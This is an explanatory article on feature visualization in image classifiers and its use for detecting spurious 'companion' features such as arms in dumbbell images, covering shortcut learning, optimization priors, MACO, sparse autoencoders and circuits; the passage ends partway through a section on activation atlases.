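# Feature visualization in image networks and the detection of unintended companion features

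## What companion features are and why classifiers learn them

Feature visualization is a method of studying a neural network by generating an image that makes a chosen part of the network respond strongly. In *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) applied it at Google to a network's "dumbbell" category. The generated dumbbells had muscular arms attached, and the researchers guessed that the network's training images might never have shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

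A companion feature is something outside a category that accompanied it in the training photographs and that the classifier treats as evidence for it, such as an arm in photographs of dumbbells. Most papers call this a "spurious feature" or a "shortcut". The classifier can fail when an object appears without its usual companion feature. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the best-known example, a network that recognises cows on grass but fails on a cow standing on a beach.

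### From pixels to a prediction

An image classifier receives a photograph as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels is therefore 150,528 numbers. These pass through a stack of layers, typically 10 to 30 in 2015, each made up of many units. A unit multiplies numbers from the previous layer by learned weights, adds up the products and, in most networks, replaces a negative sum with zero. The result is called the unit's activation. Units in early layers tend to respond to edges and corners, units in middle layers to parts such as a door or a leaf, and units near the end to whole objects.

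Most image networks run each detector at every position in the picture. A neuron is a detector at one position, and a channel is that detector across all positions. The term "unit" covers neurons, channels, directions in activation space (weighted combinations of neurons), and the class scores at the network's output.

A class score, or logit, is the network's raw score for one category. Write φⱼ(x) for the activation of unit j in the last layer before the output, given photograph x. The score of category k is then

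fₖ(x) = Σⱼ wₖⱼ φⱼ(x) + bₖ

where wₖⱼ is the weight that connects unit j to category k and bₖ is a constant. One widely used network, ResNet-50, has 2,048 such units feeding the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. A last step called softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, which turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The category with the highest probability is the prediction. It follows that adding an amount *a* to one class score multiplies the odds of that category by *e* to the power *a*.

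The formula does not specify which units respond to parts of the object itself, so a unit that responds to forearms can have a positive weight towards "dumbbell" just as easily as one that responds to iron discs.

Training usually sets the network's weights by computing a loss for each labelled photograph, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label, and then shifting every weight slightly to lower that loss. The loss depends only on how much probability the network gave to the correct label. Geirhos and colleagues write that this kind of learning picks any feature that is enough to tell the categories apart in the given data, without modelling what a realistic example looks like.

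### Core, companion and harmful features

*Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) defines core features as those that are always part of the object, and spurious features as those that are likely to occur with it but are not part of it. For example, fingers are a spurious feature for the category "band aid".

In *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022), Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues search ImageNet for companion features and describe them using sets. Cₖ is the set of all images that contain an object of category k, and S is the set of all images that contain some feature s.

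- The feature is *correlated* with the category when it occurs both with and without the object, so that Cₖ ∩ S and S ∖ Cₖ both have members. Bird feeders appear in photographs of hummingbirds, and also in photographs without any.
- It is *spurious* (a companion feature, in the terms used here) when the classifier has picked it up as a feature of the category.
- It is *harmful* when the feature alone is enough to trigger the category, so that the classifier predicts k on images in S ∖ Cₖ.

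Taken literally, the formal definition of "correlated" admits almost any feature, since one photograph of a hummingbird near a chair would make chairs qualify. The accompanying text narrows this to features that occur *frequently* with the object but whose presence does not imply the object. Neuhaus and colleagues concede that a proper definition is difficult.

They also distinguish two ways a companion feature does harm, and one feature can do both. In a *class extension*, the classifier assigns a category to images that show the companion without the object, such as labeling a bird feeder with no bird "hummingbird". With a *shared feature*, two categories have the same companion, but it appears in more of one category's training photographs. Water jets occur with both fireboats and fountains, but more often with fireboats, so the classifier labels fountains with a jet "fireboat".

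### What an arm is worth as evidence

To see why training rewards a classifier for learning companion features, suppose that 1,000 photographs in a collection of 100,000 show a dumbbell. Of those, 900 also show an arm, compared with 5% of the other 99,000.

| | Arm | No arm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dumbbell | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| No dumbbell | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |

Before we look at a photograph, the chance that it shows a dumbbell is 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. An arm is visible in 90% of dumbbell photographs and 5% of the rest, so seeing an arm multiplies the odds by 90/5 = 18. The odds become 18 to 99, a chance of about 15%, which matches the table (900 out of 5,850). In a network, a forearm unit that adds about 2.9 to the "dumbbell" score has the same effect, because *e* to the power 2.9 is about 18.

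An arm alone brings the chance of a dumbbell to only 15%, but it is useful evidence when the dumbbell isn't in plain view, which is often the case. Suppose a towel covers most of the dumbbell, and the bit of metal bar still showing is 20 times as common in dumbbell photographs as in others. The bar alone brings the chance to 17%. If the bar and arm count as independent evidence, together they bring it to 78%, and the loss on that photograph drops from 1.78 to 0.24. When the dumbbell is in full view, with evidence worth a factor of 10,000, the arm raises the chance only from 99.0% to 99.9%, and the loss barely changes. On a photograph of an arm next to a towel rail, the same weight on the arm increases the loss. The average loss over the collection still falls, because arms are 18 times as common in its dumbbell photographs as in its other photographs.

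The example also shows when a companion feature becomes harmful. If fewer than 900 of the other 99,000 photographs showed an arm (about 0.9% instead of 5%), an arm alone would make "dumbbell" more likely than not. Real collections can be far more lopsided. Neuhaus and colleagues found a bird feeder in 15% of ImageNet's hummingbird training photographs and no hummingbird feeders in any other category. The training data therefore contains no counterexamples that would lower the weight the classifier gives to the feeder.

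### Reliance where the object would have been enough

Classifiers can learn to rely on a companion feature even when the core feature determines the label perfectly. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) study why in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, using a deliberately simple case. Each example has a label of +1 or −1 and consists of 300 numbers. One number, the core feature, equals the label. Another, the companion, is ten times as large and has the same sign as the label in 90% of training examples. The other 298 are random noise. A linear classifier trained in the standard way on 1,000 such examples classified all of them correctly. On test data where the companion's sign matched the label only 10% of the time, its accuracy was below 40%, worse than chance.

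Their explanation is that the loss keeps shrinking as scores grow, even after every answer is correct, so training drifts towards the solution with the widest margin between the classes for a given size of weights. Since the companion number is large, a small weight on it adds a lot to the margin. The companion points the wrong way in roughly 100 training examples, and the classifier fits those through their noise, in effect memorising them.

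Puli and colleagues built the size advantage into their set-up to mirror the observation that networks usually learn shortcuts first. A linear model cannot show whether an arm has any such advantage over iron discs in a real network. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, also dispute that margins are the main explanation. In their analysis of linear networks, features that dominate the training data retain a large influence on the output after training, and the preference for them remains when the margin is controlled. They report similar behaviour in a small nonlinear network and in a ResNet-18. The mechanism therefore remains partly unresolved, but both accounts predict reliance on the companion even when the object alone would be enough.

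### Why an ordinary test does not expose it

Developers usually test a classifier on photographs held back at random from the same collection as its training photographs. A random tenth of the constructed collection would contain about 100 dumbbells, about 90 of them with arms. A classifier that missed every armless dumbbell would misclassify about ten of the 10,000 test photographs, which would lower its overall accuracy by about a tenth of a percentage point.

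Geirhos and colleagues show the same thing in a small experiment. They trained a small network to distinguish stars from moons, using pictures in which stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons were always in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but these could not reveal whether it had learned shape or position, since either was enough to classify them correctly. When position no longer indicated the category, accuracy fell to chance, because the network had learned position rather than shape.

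Testing detects some kinds of harm better than others. A shared feature lowers test accuracy because the test set contains fountains and the classifier gets some of them wrong. But a class extension causes errors on images that the test set does not include, such as a feeder with no bird. Neuhaus and colleagues point out that monitoring test performance cannot detect a class extension, and that people will probably notice it only after deployment.

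Larger datasets do not obviously fix this, because many of the correlations exist in the world too, where cows do mostly stand on grass. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) averaged the predictions of CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text, over images that shared a background. For railway tracks, the top predictions were locomotive, bullet train and freight car, which the paper attributes to tracks and trains occurring together in the training data. Large vision-language models make related mistakes. In one example from *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), a model describes a person walking with ski poles as skiing.

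### Context as legitimate evidence

People also use context, with good reason. In *Putting visual object recognition in context*, Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman (2019) showed volunteers an image for a fifth of a second and asked them to name one object in it. For the smallest objects (16 to 32 pixels in a 1,024 by 1,280 image), volunteers who saw only the object's own rectangle were right 14% of the time, and seeing the whole scene made them 4.7 times as accurate. For the largest objects, seeing the whole scene made them only 1.1 times as accurate. A network that the team designed to combine object and surroundings followed the same pattern, with factors of 2.5 and 1.05. Context can also mislead people. In *When Pigs Fly* (2021), volunteers did worse on small objects that floated in mid-air or appeared among things they don't normally appear with than on the same objects with no surroundings.

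Some engineers add context deliberately. In *Improving Classification of Occluded Objects through Scene Context*, King, Leeds and colleagues (2025) multiplied a detector's score for each possible grocery item by how often that item occurs in that kind of scene. This slightly improved results on partly hidden groceries. But cartons of orange juice make up 21% of the items in their refrigerator scenes and none of those in their cupboard scenes, so the same multiplication gives a carton in a cupboard a score of zero, however clearly it shows.

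Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, object to dismissing frequent co-occurrences as "spurious correlations". They cite an experiment by Taesiri and colleagues on part of ImageNet, in which a classifier trained on backgrounds alone correctly classified nearly 75% of the images that an object-only classifier had misclassified. They propose keeping the background and trying to limit its influence to cases where it helps.

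Whether a companion feature is unintended is therefore a human judgement. Statisticians call a correlation spurious when it is not causal, but *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) found very few machine-learning papers that rely on a causal definition. Researchers instead ask whether the feature is relevant to the task, whether it generalises to new data, whether a person would use it, and whether using it does social or ethical harm. For the arm in dumbbell photographs, the answers differ. The arm is irrelevant to what a dumbbell is, and it doesn't help identify dumbbells on a shop rack, but a person would use it to interpret a blurred photograph, and using it does no harm in an app that sorts holiday pictures. The definition of a harmful companion feature depends less on judgement. Labelling a bare arm "dumbbell" is an error for nearly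 any purpose, and anyone with a photograph of a bare arm can check whether a classifier does this.

### Visualizations, dataset examples and attribution maps

Three kinds of picture can point to a companion feature. Dataset examples are the real photographs that activate a unit most. For a "dumbbell" score, they might all show an arm and a dumbbell together, which leaves open which of the two the unit responds to. An attribution map, or saliency map, marks the regions of one photograph that influenced the network's output for it. In feature visualization, an optimizer alters an image, often starting from random noise, until the unit's activation is high. According to *Feature Visualization* (2017), this separates what causes a unit's response from what merely correlates with the cause. For example, Singla and Feizi describe a unit whose attribution map covered both a cougar and the wires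 in front of it. It became clear that the unit responded to the wires only when they optimized the image to raise the unit's activation. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, 2026) also notes that some attribution methods draw plausible maps even for networks with random weights. Optimized images usually show one extreme case, while dataset examples can show the whole range of things a unit responds to. And an optimized image of a dumbbell with an arm attached is evidence that arms raise the score, but it does not show that an arm alone would make the network predict "dumbbell".

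## How feature visualization works and what it shows about units

Feature visualization adjusts the image and keeps the network's weights fixed, the reverse of training. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues introduced the method in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009) as "activation maximization", a name still in use. They first considered collecting the existing images that activate a unit most, but someone then has to decide how many to keep and what they have in common, and often only part of each image matters. They saw no reason to limit the search to existing images, so they searched among all possible images.

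### The objective and the algorithm

Write a(x) for the activation of the chosen unit on image x. Most methods look for

x* = arg max [ a(x) − λR(x) ]

x* is the image that maximizes the activation minus a penalty. The penalty R(x) is large for images that look unnatural, and λ sets its weight. This penalty is one kind of prior, a constraint that keeps the image looking similar to natural images.

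Erhan and colleagues used no penalty. They only considered images of a fixed norm (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values). Some limit of this kind is necessary, because a first-layer unit computes a weighted sum of pixel values. Doubling every pixel value doubles the sum, so there is no largest activation. With the norm fixed, the best image for a first-layer unit is a scaled copy of the unit's own weights. Deeper units have no such simple solution, so the algorithm has to search:

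1. Fill an image with random noise.
2. Shift, scale and rotate it by small random amounts.
3. Run it through the network and compute the gradient, which gives, for every pixel value, how much the objective would change if that value rose slightly.
4. Move every pixel value a small step in the direction that raises the objective: x ← x + η ∂[a(x) − λR(x)]/∂x, where η is the step size.
5. Return to step 2, and stop after a few hundred or a few thousand rounds.

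Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert ran 2,560 rounds for most of the images in *Feature Visualization*. In each round, they padded the image by 16 pixels, shifted it by up to 16, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, shifted it again by up to 8 pixels and cropped the padding. The procedure has changed little since then. *SALVE* (2025) uses a similar sequence, with penalties on large pixel values and on differences between neighbouring pixels.

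The search can end at different images depending on the starting noise. Erhan and colleagues ran it nine times per unit on networks trained on handwritten digits and on 12 by 12 patches of natural photographs. To their surprise, most runs for a unit ended at roughly the same pattern. When they fed each pattern back into the network, it mostly activated the unit they had made it for and not the others. On 20 by 20 patches, however, the runs ended at different patterns, and they suspected that larger images were too complex for one pattern to summarise a unit. A 224 by 224 photograph has about 125 times as many pixels as those patches, so it is best to treat a modern feature visualization as one of many images the search could have produced.

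### Choosing the target

The target can be a neuron, a channel or a whole layer. A neuron gives a pattern at one position, while a channel gives a pattern that may repeat across the image. The most direct target for finding companion features is a class score. An arm in an image made for the "dumbbell" score is evidence about what the network associates with dumbbells, whereas an arm in an image made for a middle-layer channel shows only that the network has an arm detector.

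Maximizing a category's probability is different from maximizing its score. Softmax divides by a total over all categories, so a category's probability rises when its own score rises and also when the other scores fall. Suppose "dumbbell" has a score of 2 and its only two rivals each score 1. The probability of "dumbbell" is 58%. If the optimizer lowers both rivals to −2, the probability rises to 96%, although the image contains no more evidence of a dumbbell than before. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) choose class scores for this reason in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*. Olah and colleagues also got better images from scores, but they weren't sure why. One possibility is that softmax is harder to optimize through.

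Feature visualization can also target a direction in activation space. *Probing the Probes* (2025) optimizes images for directions that represent concepts such as "boat" or "horse", using an objective that measures how closely the network's activations align with the direction. The paper compares two kinds of direction, Segmentation-CAVs and Classifier-CAVs, which are found by different methods. The Segmentation-CAVs produced images of boats with less water, cars with less road and horses with less grass than the Classifier-CAVs did. Two directions labeled "boat" can therefore differ in how much water they include.

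### Why unconstrained optimization produces noise

Without a prior, the algorithm mostly produces fine-grained noise that activates the unit very strongly. This happens partly because an image has so many pixel values, more than 150,000 in a 224 by 224 photograph. The optimizer can change each value by a hundredth of its range, which a person would barely see, in whichever direction raises the activation. If the unit's response is roughly linear over such small changes, their combined effect can match that of changing about 1,500 values by their full range. Adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes that make a classifier wrong, work by the same sensitivity to many small changes.

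*Feature Visualization* also attributes the noise partly to the network's design. Many layers skip positions or pool neighbouring ones to shrink the image, and the gradient picks up a checkerboard pattern each time it passes back through such a layer. Olah and colleagues say they don't fully understand the noise.

Researchers have tried several remedies, most of them priors on the image. One is to penalize fine detail directly. The total variation penalty, which Mahendran and Vedaldi introduced in 2015, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Blurring the image slightly at every step has a similar effect. Both methods also suppress real edges, because edges are sharp differences between neighbouring pixels too. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) combined several new penalties of this general kind and got more recognisable images than earlier work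 had.

The random shifts in step 2 instead favor patterns that survive small movements. If a checkerboard of alternating light and dark pixels raises a unit's activation, shifting it by one pixel turns it into its negative, which lowers the activation by the same amount if the response is linear. Over many random shifts, these effects cancel out, so the optimizer doesn't build up the checkerboard. A dumbbell is almost unchanged by a one-pixel shift, so the optimizer can still build it up.

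Another remedy is to change what the optimizer adjusts. Any image is a sum of waves, from broad gradients of light to fine ripples, and the Fourier transform converts between pixels and waves. Instead of pixel values, the optimizer adjusts the strengths of the waves, rescaled so that a step of a given size changes coarse structure more than fine detail:

x = F⁻¹(w ⊙ z)

Here z holds the numbers that the optimizer adjusts, w is larger for coarser waves, ⊙ multiplies the two entry by entry and F⁻¹ turns waves back into pixels. The best possible images are the same as before, but the optimizer takes a different path towards them. The path matters in practice because the search never really finishes. Olah and colleagues found that images kept improving as they multiplied the number of steps, and they could not tell whether the new path only sped up the search or also led it to different images.

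The strongest remedy is a learned prior. For example, researchers can train a generator, a network that turns a short list of numbers into a realistic picture, and have the optimizer adjust those numbers instead of the pixels. Every candidate then looks more or less like a photograph. Later work uses diffusion models, the technology behind most image-generation tools, for the same purpose.

### Fixing the spectrum

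The Fourier method worked well on the networks of its time but less well on later ones. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) used it in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* to make images for all 1,000 ImageNet categories with a vision transformer, a type of network that processes an image as a grid of patches. On average, the images had far more energy in fine ripples than real photographs do. Fel and colleagues did not see this excess with older networks such as VGG.

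Their method, MACO, relies on the fact that each wave has a magnitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where its crests fall). People recognise objects mainly from phase. MACO therefore sets every magnitude to its average over natural photographs and lets the optimizer adjust only the phases:

x = F⁻¹(r · exp(iφ))

where r holds the fixed magnitudes and φ the phases. The image cannot fill up with fine ripples, because the energy at each frequency never changes. Beyond that, the method needs only added noise and random crops, and no penalty to tune. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses it to draw what a chosen group of neurons responds to.

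To compare methods, Fel and colleagues made images for three networks and tested them on six other classifiers. In all 18 pairings, the other classifier recognised the intended category more often in MACO images than in Fourier images. For example, with images made from a ResNet, VGG16 recognised the category in 90% of MACO images and 20% of Fourier images. Volunteers also predicted units' responses better from MACO images. For an audit, though, agreement between classifiers is a doubtful measure of quality. If one network had an unusual companion feature, the other six might well fail to recognise the intended category in an image that showed the feature faithfully.

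The MACO paper's own measurements also show that more realistic images activate a unit less strongly. For one transformer, the average class score of the MACO images was about 5 with noise and crops, 8.2 without the crops, and 11.7 without either, while the images became steadily less like photographs of the category. An auditor looking at a readable visualization is therefore not seeing the image that activates the unit most.

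Fel and colleagues acknowledge that a visualization may have to depart from the spectrum of natural images to reveal a spurious feature. A visualization held to that spectrum seems likely to miss a wire fence, since so much of the fence's energy lies in thin repeated lines. But an average spectrum contains no information about which objects appear together, so MACO's fixed magnitudes seem unlikely to add an arm to a dumbbell, though a generator trained on photographs easily could.

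### Causes, correlates and the price of realism

*Feature Visualization* claims that optimization separates the causes of a response from their correlates. The basis for this claim is that an optimizer can add a dumbbell without an arm, and adding anything that leaves the activation unchanged does not improve its objective.

A constructed example makes the claim precise. Let *d* be the amount of dumbbell in an image and *r* the amount of arm, and suppose that a unit's activation is 3d + r. With a penalty of (d² + r²)/2 on large amounts of anything, the optimizer maximizes

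3d + r − (d² + r²)/2

Setting the two derivatives, 3 − d and 1 − r, to zero gives d = 3 and r = 1, so the image shows the dumbbell and the arm in proportion to their weights. A unit with no weight on arms has the objective 3d − (d² + r²)/2, which gives d = 3 and r = 0. Its image contains no arm, even if every dumbbell in the training photographs had one, so the claim holds for both units.

Now give that second unit a prior that ties arms to dumbbells, as a generator trained on the same photographs might. An extra penalty of (d − r)²/2 punishes images in which the two amounts differ:

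3d − (d² + r²)/2 − (d − r)²/2

The derivatives are 3 − 2d + r and d − 2r, and setting them to zero gives d = 2 and r = 1. The image contains the same amount of arm as the image for the unit that did respond to arms, but here the arm comes entirely from the prior.

The table multiplies the extra penalty by a strength *c*, so that c = 0 means no tie between arms and dumbbells.

| Strength of the tie | Unit with an arm weight of 1 | Unit with no arm weight |
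|---|---|---|
| c = 0 | d = 3, r = 1 | d = 3, r = 0 |
| c = 0.1 | d = 2.83, r = 1.17 | d = 2.75, r = 0.25 |
| c = 1 | d = 2.33, r = 1.67 | d = 2, r = 1 |

An auditor cannot tell from one image whether the arm came from the unit or the prior. Weakening the prior helps, because the arm then fades if it came from the prior and stays if it came from the unit. Erasing the arm from the finished image and running the network again also helps. With c = 0, the activation of the arm-weighted unit falls from 10 to 9. The activation of the other unit, with c = 1, stays at 6.

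Olah and colleagues describe this trade-off as a spectrum that runs from optimization without any prior, which produces noise, to dataset examples, which are realistic but full of correlations. Weak priors avoid misleading correlations but give images with less connection to how the network is used, and strong priors do the opposite. A version of the problem had already appeared in 2009, when Erhan and colleagues also studied a network that could generate images and made it do so with one unit switched on. The results looked like whole digits, while activation maximization on the same kind of network gave something closer to parts of digits. They thought the parts might be the more accurate picture of what a single unit does.

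Weak priors can also introduce biases, as *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) warns of hand-designed penalties. In the example above, though, the plain penalty on large amounts only shrinks what the unit responds to; adding an arm requires a prior that encodes what photographs look like.

The example also assumes that the effects of dumbbell and arm add up. In a real network, an arm might affect the unit only when it holds something, and the optimized image would not reveal this condition. Experiments are needed to test whether causes found in optimized images also apply to ordinary photographs, and Fel and colleagues cite research in which people learned more from dataset examples.

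### What units show from layer to layer

Zhu and Cangelosi traced the progression from edges to objects by running the Fourier version of the algorithm for 1,000 steps on several networks. In MobileNet, a small image classifier, the images showed edges, stripes and fine textures for early layers, honeycombs, grids and spirals for middle layers, and fur, eyes and flower-like shapes for later layers. For the class scores, all four networks they tested produced red and black spots for "ladybug", orange and black wings for "monarch butterfly", and yellow-green clusters for "pineapple".

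Erhan and colleagues had seen the beginnings of the same progression in much smaller networks. Some units in the second and third layers responded to corners, and some in the third layer of the digit networks responded to shapes that nearly formed digits. They also found that judging a network by its first layer can be misleading. The first-layer patterns in one network looked so unpromising that the researchers might have dismissed it as a poor model of natural images if they had not visualized the layers above.

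Vision transformers are harder to interpret with feature visualization. In the one Zhu and Cangelosi tested, the first two layers produced dots, lines and stripes, but by layer 5 the images were complex and spread out. The class images had no clear boundaries. Zhu and Cangelosi attribute this to attention, which mixes information between distant patches. But they used the Fourier method, and Fel and colleagues had already found that it lets too much fine detail into transformer images. The blur may therefore come from the method as much as from the network.

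These descriptions all depend on people naming what they see in the images, which is easiest for the network's earliest and latest layers, where labels such as "stripes" and "ladybug" are hard to dispute. In a middle-layer image, one person might see a honeycomb and another a wire fence, and that difference matters in an audit of companion features.

### Showing more than one side of a unit

A "dumbbell" score might rise both for a dumbbell held in a fist and for a row of dumbbells on a rack, but a single optimized image could show only the held dumbbell. One remedy is to optimize several images at once with an objective that also favors differences between them.

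The diversity term in *Feature Visualization* measures difference through a table, G, for each image. The entry for channels *i* and *j* is the product of their activations at each position, summed over all positions, so the table records which patterns occur together but not where. The term is then

C = −Σ cos(Gₐ, G_b), summed over all pairs of images a and b

where cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for tables with the same proportions and smaller for tables that differ. The optimizer maximizes C along with the unit's activation.

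For one unit, ordinary optimization gave what looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. The diverse set included images without eyes, which suggested that the unit mainly responded to fur texture. Dataset examples supported this reading and included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations*, used a similar search to find invariances, the changes to an image that leave a unit's response the same.

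A diverse set of images is more informative about companion features than a single image. If some of the images for "dumbbell" score highly without an arm, the network does not require one. If every image has an arm, it is more likely that the network relies on arms, though the optimizer may just have failed to find a high-scoring image without one.

Olah and colleagues report that the diversity term can also make unrelated details, such as eyes, appear in the images because it pushes them to differ. An arm that appears in one image out of four might therefore be an artefact. The term also doesn't divide a unit's responses along natural lines. For a unit that responded to balls, Olah and colleagues would have liked it to separate footballs clearly from golf and tennis balls, but it doesn't. Earlier researchers had grouped a unit's dataset examples and optimized one image per group, or had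 started the search from different photographs. Grouping real photographs can give more natural divisions, but it ties the result to the dataset again.

### Units that mix unrelated things

Some units, which researchers call polysemantic, respond to things that have no visible connection to each other. In *Feature Visualization*, a diverse set of images for one neuron showed cats, foxes and the bodies of cars. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives cellphones and rulers as another example.

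Mixed units complicate an audit. If an image for a middle-layer unit shows a dumbbell and an arm, the network may have learned that arms go with dumbbells, or the unit may respond to two separate things that later layers distinguish using other units. The image looks the same in both cases. This is less of a problem for class scores, since training gives each one a definite meaning, but it still affects an auditor who wants to know which units feed a class score.

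A leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Each concept then corresponds to a combination of neurons, and each neuron helps represent several concepts. For example, three concepts can share two neurons if each is represented by a different mixture of the two. Concepts interfere when they occur together, but most pairs rarely occur together.

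If this is right, the natural unit is a direction in activation space rather than a single neuron. Directions can be meaningful. When Olah and colleagues added a neuron for "black and white" to a neuron for "mosaic", the optimized image was a black and white mosaic. But they had almost no idea how to choose directions. Random directions often looked interpretable to them, though less often than single neurons did.

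### Sparse autoencoders in vision transformers

A sparse autoencoder is a way to find directions automatically. It is a small auxiliary network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of many features, with only a few active at once. For a list of activations *h*, a common version computes

z = TopK(W₁(h − b)) and ĥ = W₂z + b

TopK keeps the *k* largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the constants b so that the reconstruction ĥ is close to h. Each entry of z is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of W₂ is that feature's direction.

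*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* tests whether these features are purer than neurons. It scores each unit by the similarity of the images that activate it, as measured by a separate image network, giving more weight to images that activate the unit strongly. In the layers of the image-and-text model CLIP, the best original neuron scored 0.01, while the best autoencoder features scored between 0.57 and 1.00. When 71 volunteers compared sets of images, their majority choice of the more focused set matched the score 79% of the time.

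However, a pure feature can still be a companion feature. A unit that responds to arms in photographs of dumbbells is activated by very similar images, so it could get an excellent score. The measure detects mixtures of unrelated things, and arms and dumbbells are related in the data.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) applies sparse autoencoders to every layer of three vision transformers. The researchers labelled about 6,600 features by hand. They and 16 volunteers from outside the field also rated a random mixture of features and neurons without knowing which was which. Both groups found the features easier to interpret than the neurons at every layer.

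The progression from early to late layers resembles the one in older networks. Early layers have features for colours and lines, many of them confined to single patches. One feature responds to an L-shaped corner only when the corner fits inside a single patch. A feature in layer 5 responds to the foreheads of many kinds of animal. Late layers have features for whole objects. The researchers also found curve detectors, which are well known from older image networks, and features that respond to a position in the image whatever it contains. Features in the middle layers were the hardest to interpret. Some seemed to respond to things like the narrow space between two objects.

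The residual replacement model links these features into a circuit, a small graph of the features that matter most for a prediction. To estimate how much an earlier feature affects the class score through a later one, it multiplies three numbers: how much the score changes with the later feature, how much the later feature changes with the earlier one, and how far the earlier feature is from its median activation. For a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, the circuit begins with features for green. Features for round shapes appear in layer 6 and develop into features for round fruit by layer 8, and in layer 9 a single feature for Granny Smiths combines colour and shape. In tests on 1,500 photographs, circuits of features accounted for 94% of the class score in one transformer, averaged over circuits of different sizes, while circuits of neurons accounted for 61%.

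Circuits can also contain companion features. In ImageNet, graffiti often appears on freight cars, and in the circuit for one such photograph, the "freight car" feature drew on features for containers, wheels and graffiti. The researchers examined seven categories that Neuhaus and colleagues had already linked to companion features, and found the companion in the circuit each time. They then switched those features off and tested random pairs of photographs, one showing the object and the other only the companion. The photograph of the object scored higher in 90.4% of pairs, averaged over the categories, up from 85.4% before the change, and overall accuracy fell by only 0.1 percentage points. A correction by Neuhaus and colleagues that uses each category's whole training set reached 91.7%. The result is impressive for circuits that each came from a single photograph, but the researchers chose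 photographs that contained the companion and knew what to look for, so the result is weaker evidence that they would have found an unknown one.

They labelled the features using dataset examples and the patches where each feature was most active. They considered optimized images but rejected them as less effective, and as less interpretable in vision transformers. This brings back the problem that optimization was supposed to solve, because what appears in a patch where a feature is active may only co-occur with whatever activates the feature.

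Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, show that a feature can be most active on a patch that did not cause its activation. A CLIP feature they named "Despair" was most active on a patch of bare floor. When they traced the activation back to the input, it came from spilled pills elsewhere in the picture, and the feature responded only when a frowning face was also present. These mismatches occur because attention carries information between patches. Han and colleagues checked 100 features in each layer by hand and found almost no mismatches in the early layers, but about 14% in layer 22. To test their tracing method, they added patches to a blank image one at a time. The patches that the tracing ranked highest restored the feature's activation faster than the patches where the feature was most active.

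Other papers intervene on the features directly. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) feeds a blank white image to a vision model, switches on one feature, and has an attached language model describe the image. Because there is no photograph, a background object such as a floor can't be mistaken for the cause. *SALVE* uses the 2009 method of optimizing an image from random noise, but for an autoencoder feature instead of a neuron.

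## Companion features found by looking at visualizations

### The dumbbell images of 2015

Mordvintsev and colleagues published the dumbbell images in June 2015 when explaining how developers can check that a network has learned the right features. Their first example was a fork, which needs a handle and two to four tines but can have any shape, size or colour. They suggested visualizing the network's representation of a fork.

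Optimizing from random noise worked poorly until the researchers added a prior that gave the image statistics like those of natural images, such as correlations between neighbouring pixels. The post shows four images made this way for "dumbbell". They contain dumbbells, but with a weightlifter's muscular arms attached. The researchers concluded that the network had "failed to completely distill the essence of a dumbbell", maybe because its training images never showed one without an arm. They added that visualization can help correct such training mishaps.

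The informal post covers this case in one paragraph and omits most of what a reader would need to check it. It doesn't name the network or its training photographs, or give the number of dumbbells in those photographs that appeared with arms. The researchers do not report testing how the network scored a bare arm or a dumbbell on a rack. They also do not report trying the proposed correction, which was to retrain the network with photographs of dumbbells without arms.

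The images are still decent evidence that the network associated arms with dumbbells. The prior the post describes concerns only general image statistics, so it is unlikely to have added the arms.

The explanation is less certain, because the real training photographs could have included plenty of armless dumbbells. In the constructed collection of 1,000 dumbbells, a tenth had no arm, and training still rewarded the classifier for giving weight to arms. Adding armless dumbbells would be the obvious fix if the training photographs had none, but if they already had a hundred, the developers could only find out how many more were enough by retraining.

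### Activation atlases

An image made for a class score shows one combination of features. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), Carter, Armstrong and colleagues wanted an overview of all the combinations that a layer commonly produces. They worked with InceptionV1, the network that won the ImageNet classification competition in 2014, and built the overview in five steps:

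1. Run one million random ImageNet training photographs through the network. For each, record the activations of one layer at one random position, which gives a list of perhaps 512 numbers.
2. Arrange the million lists on a flat map with an algorithm that places similar lists close together.
3. Draw a grid over the map and average the lists in each cell.
4. Optimize an image for each average.
5. Estimate how much each cell supports each category.

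For step 4, write v for the average and h for the activations that the image produces. The optimizer maximizes

(h · v) × cos(h, v)ⁿ

The first factor rewards strong activations in the direction of v. The second rewards activations in the same proportions as v, and a larger n gives it more weight. For step 5, the researchers multiplied each activation by the rate at which the class score rises with it, summed the products, and averaged the totals over the cell.

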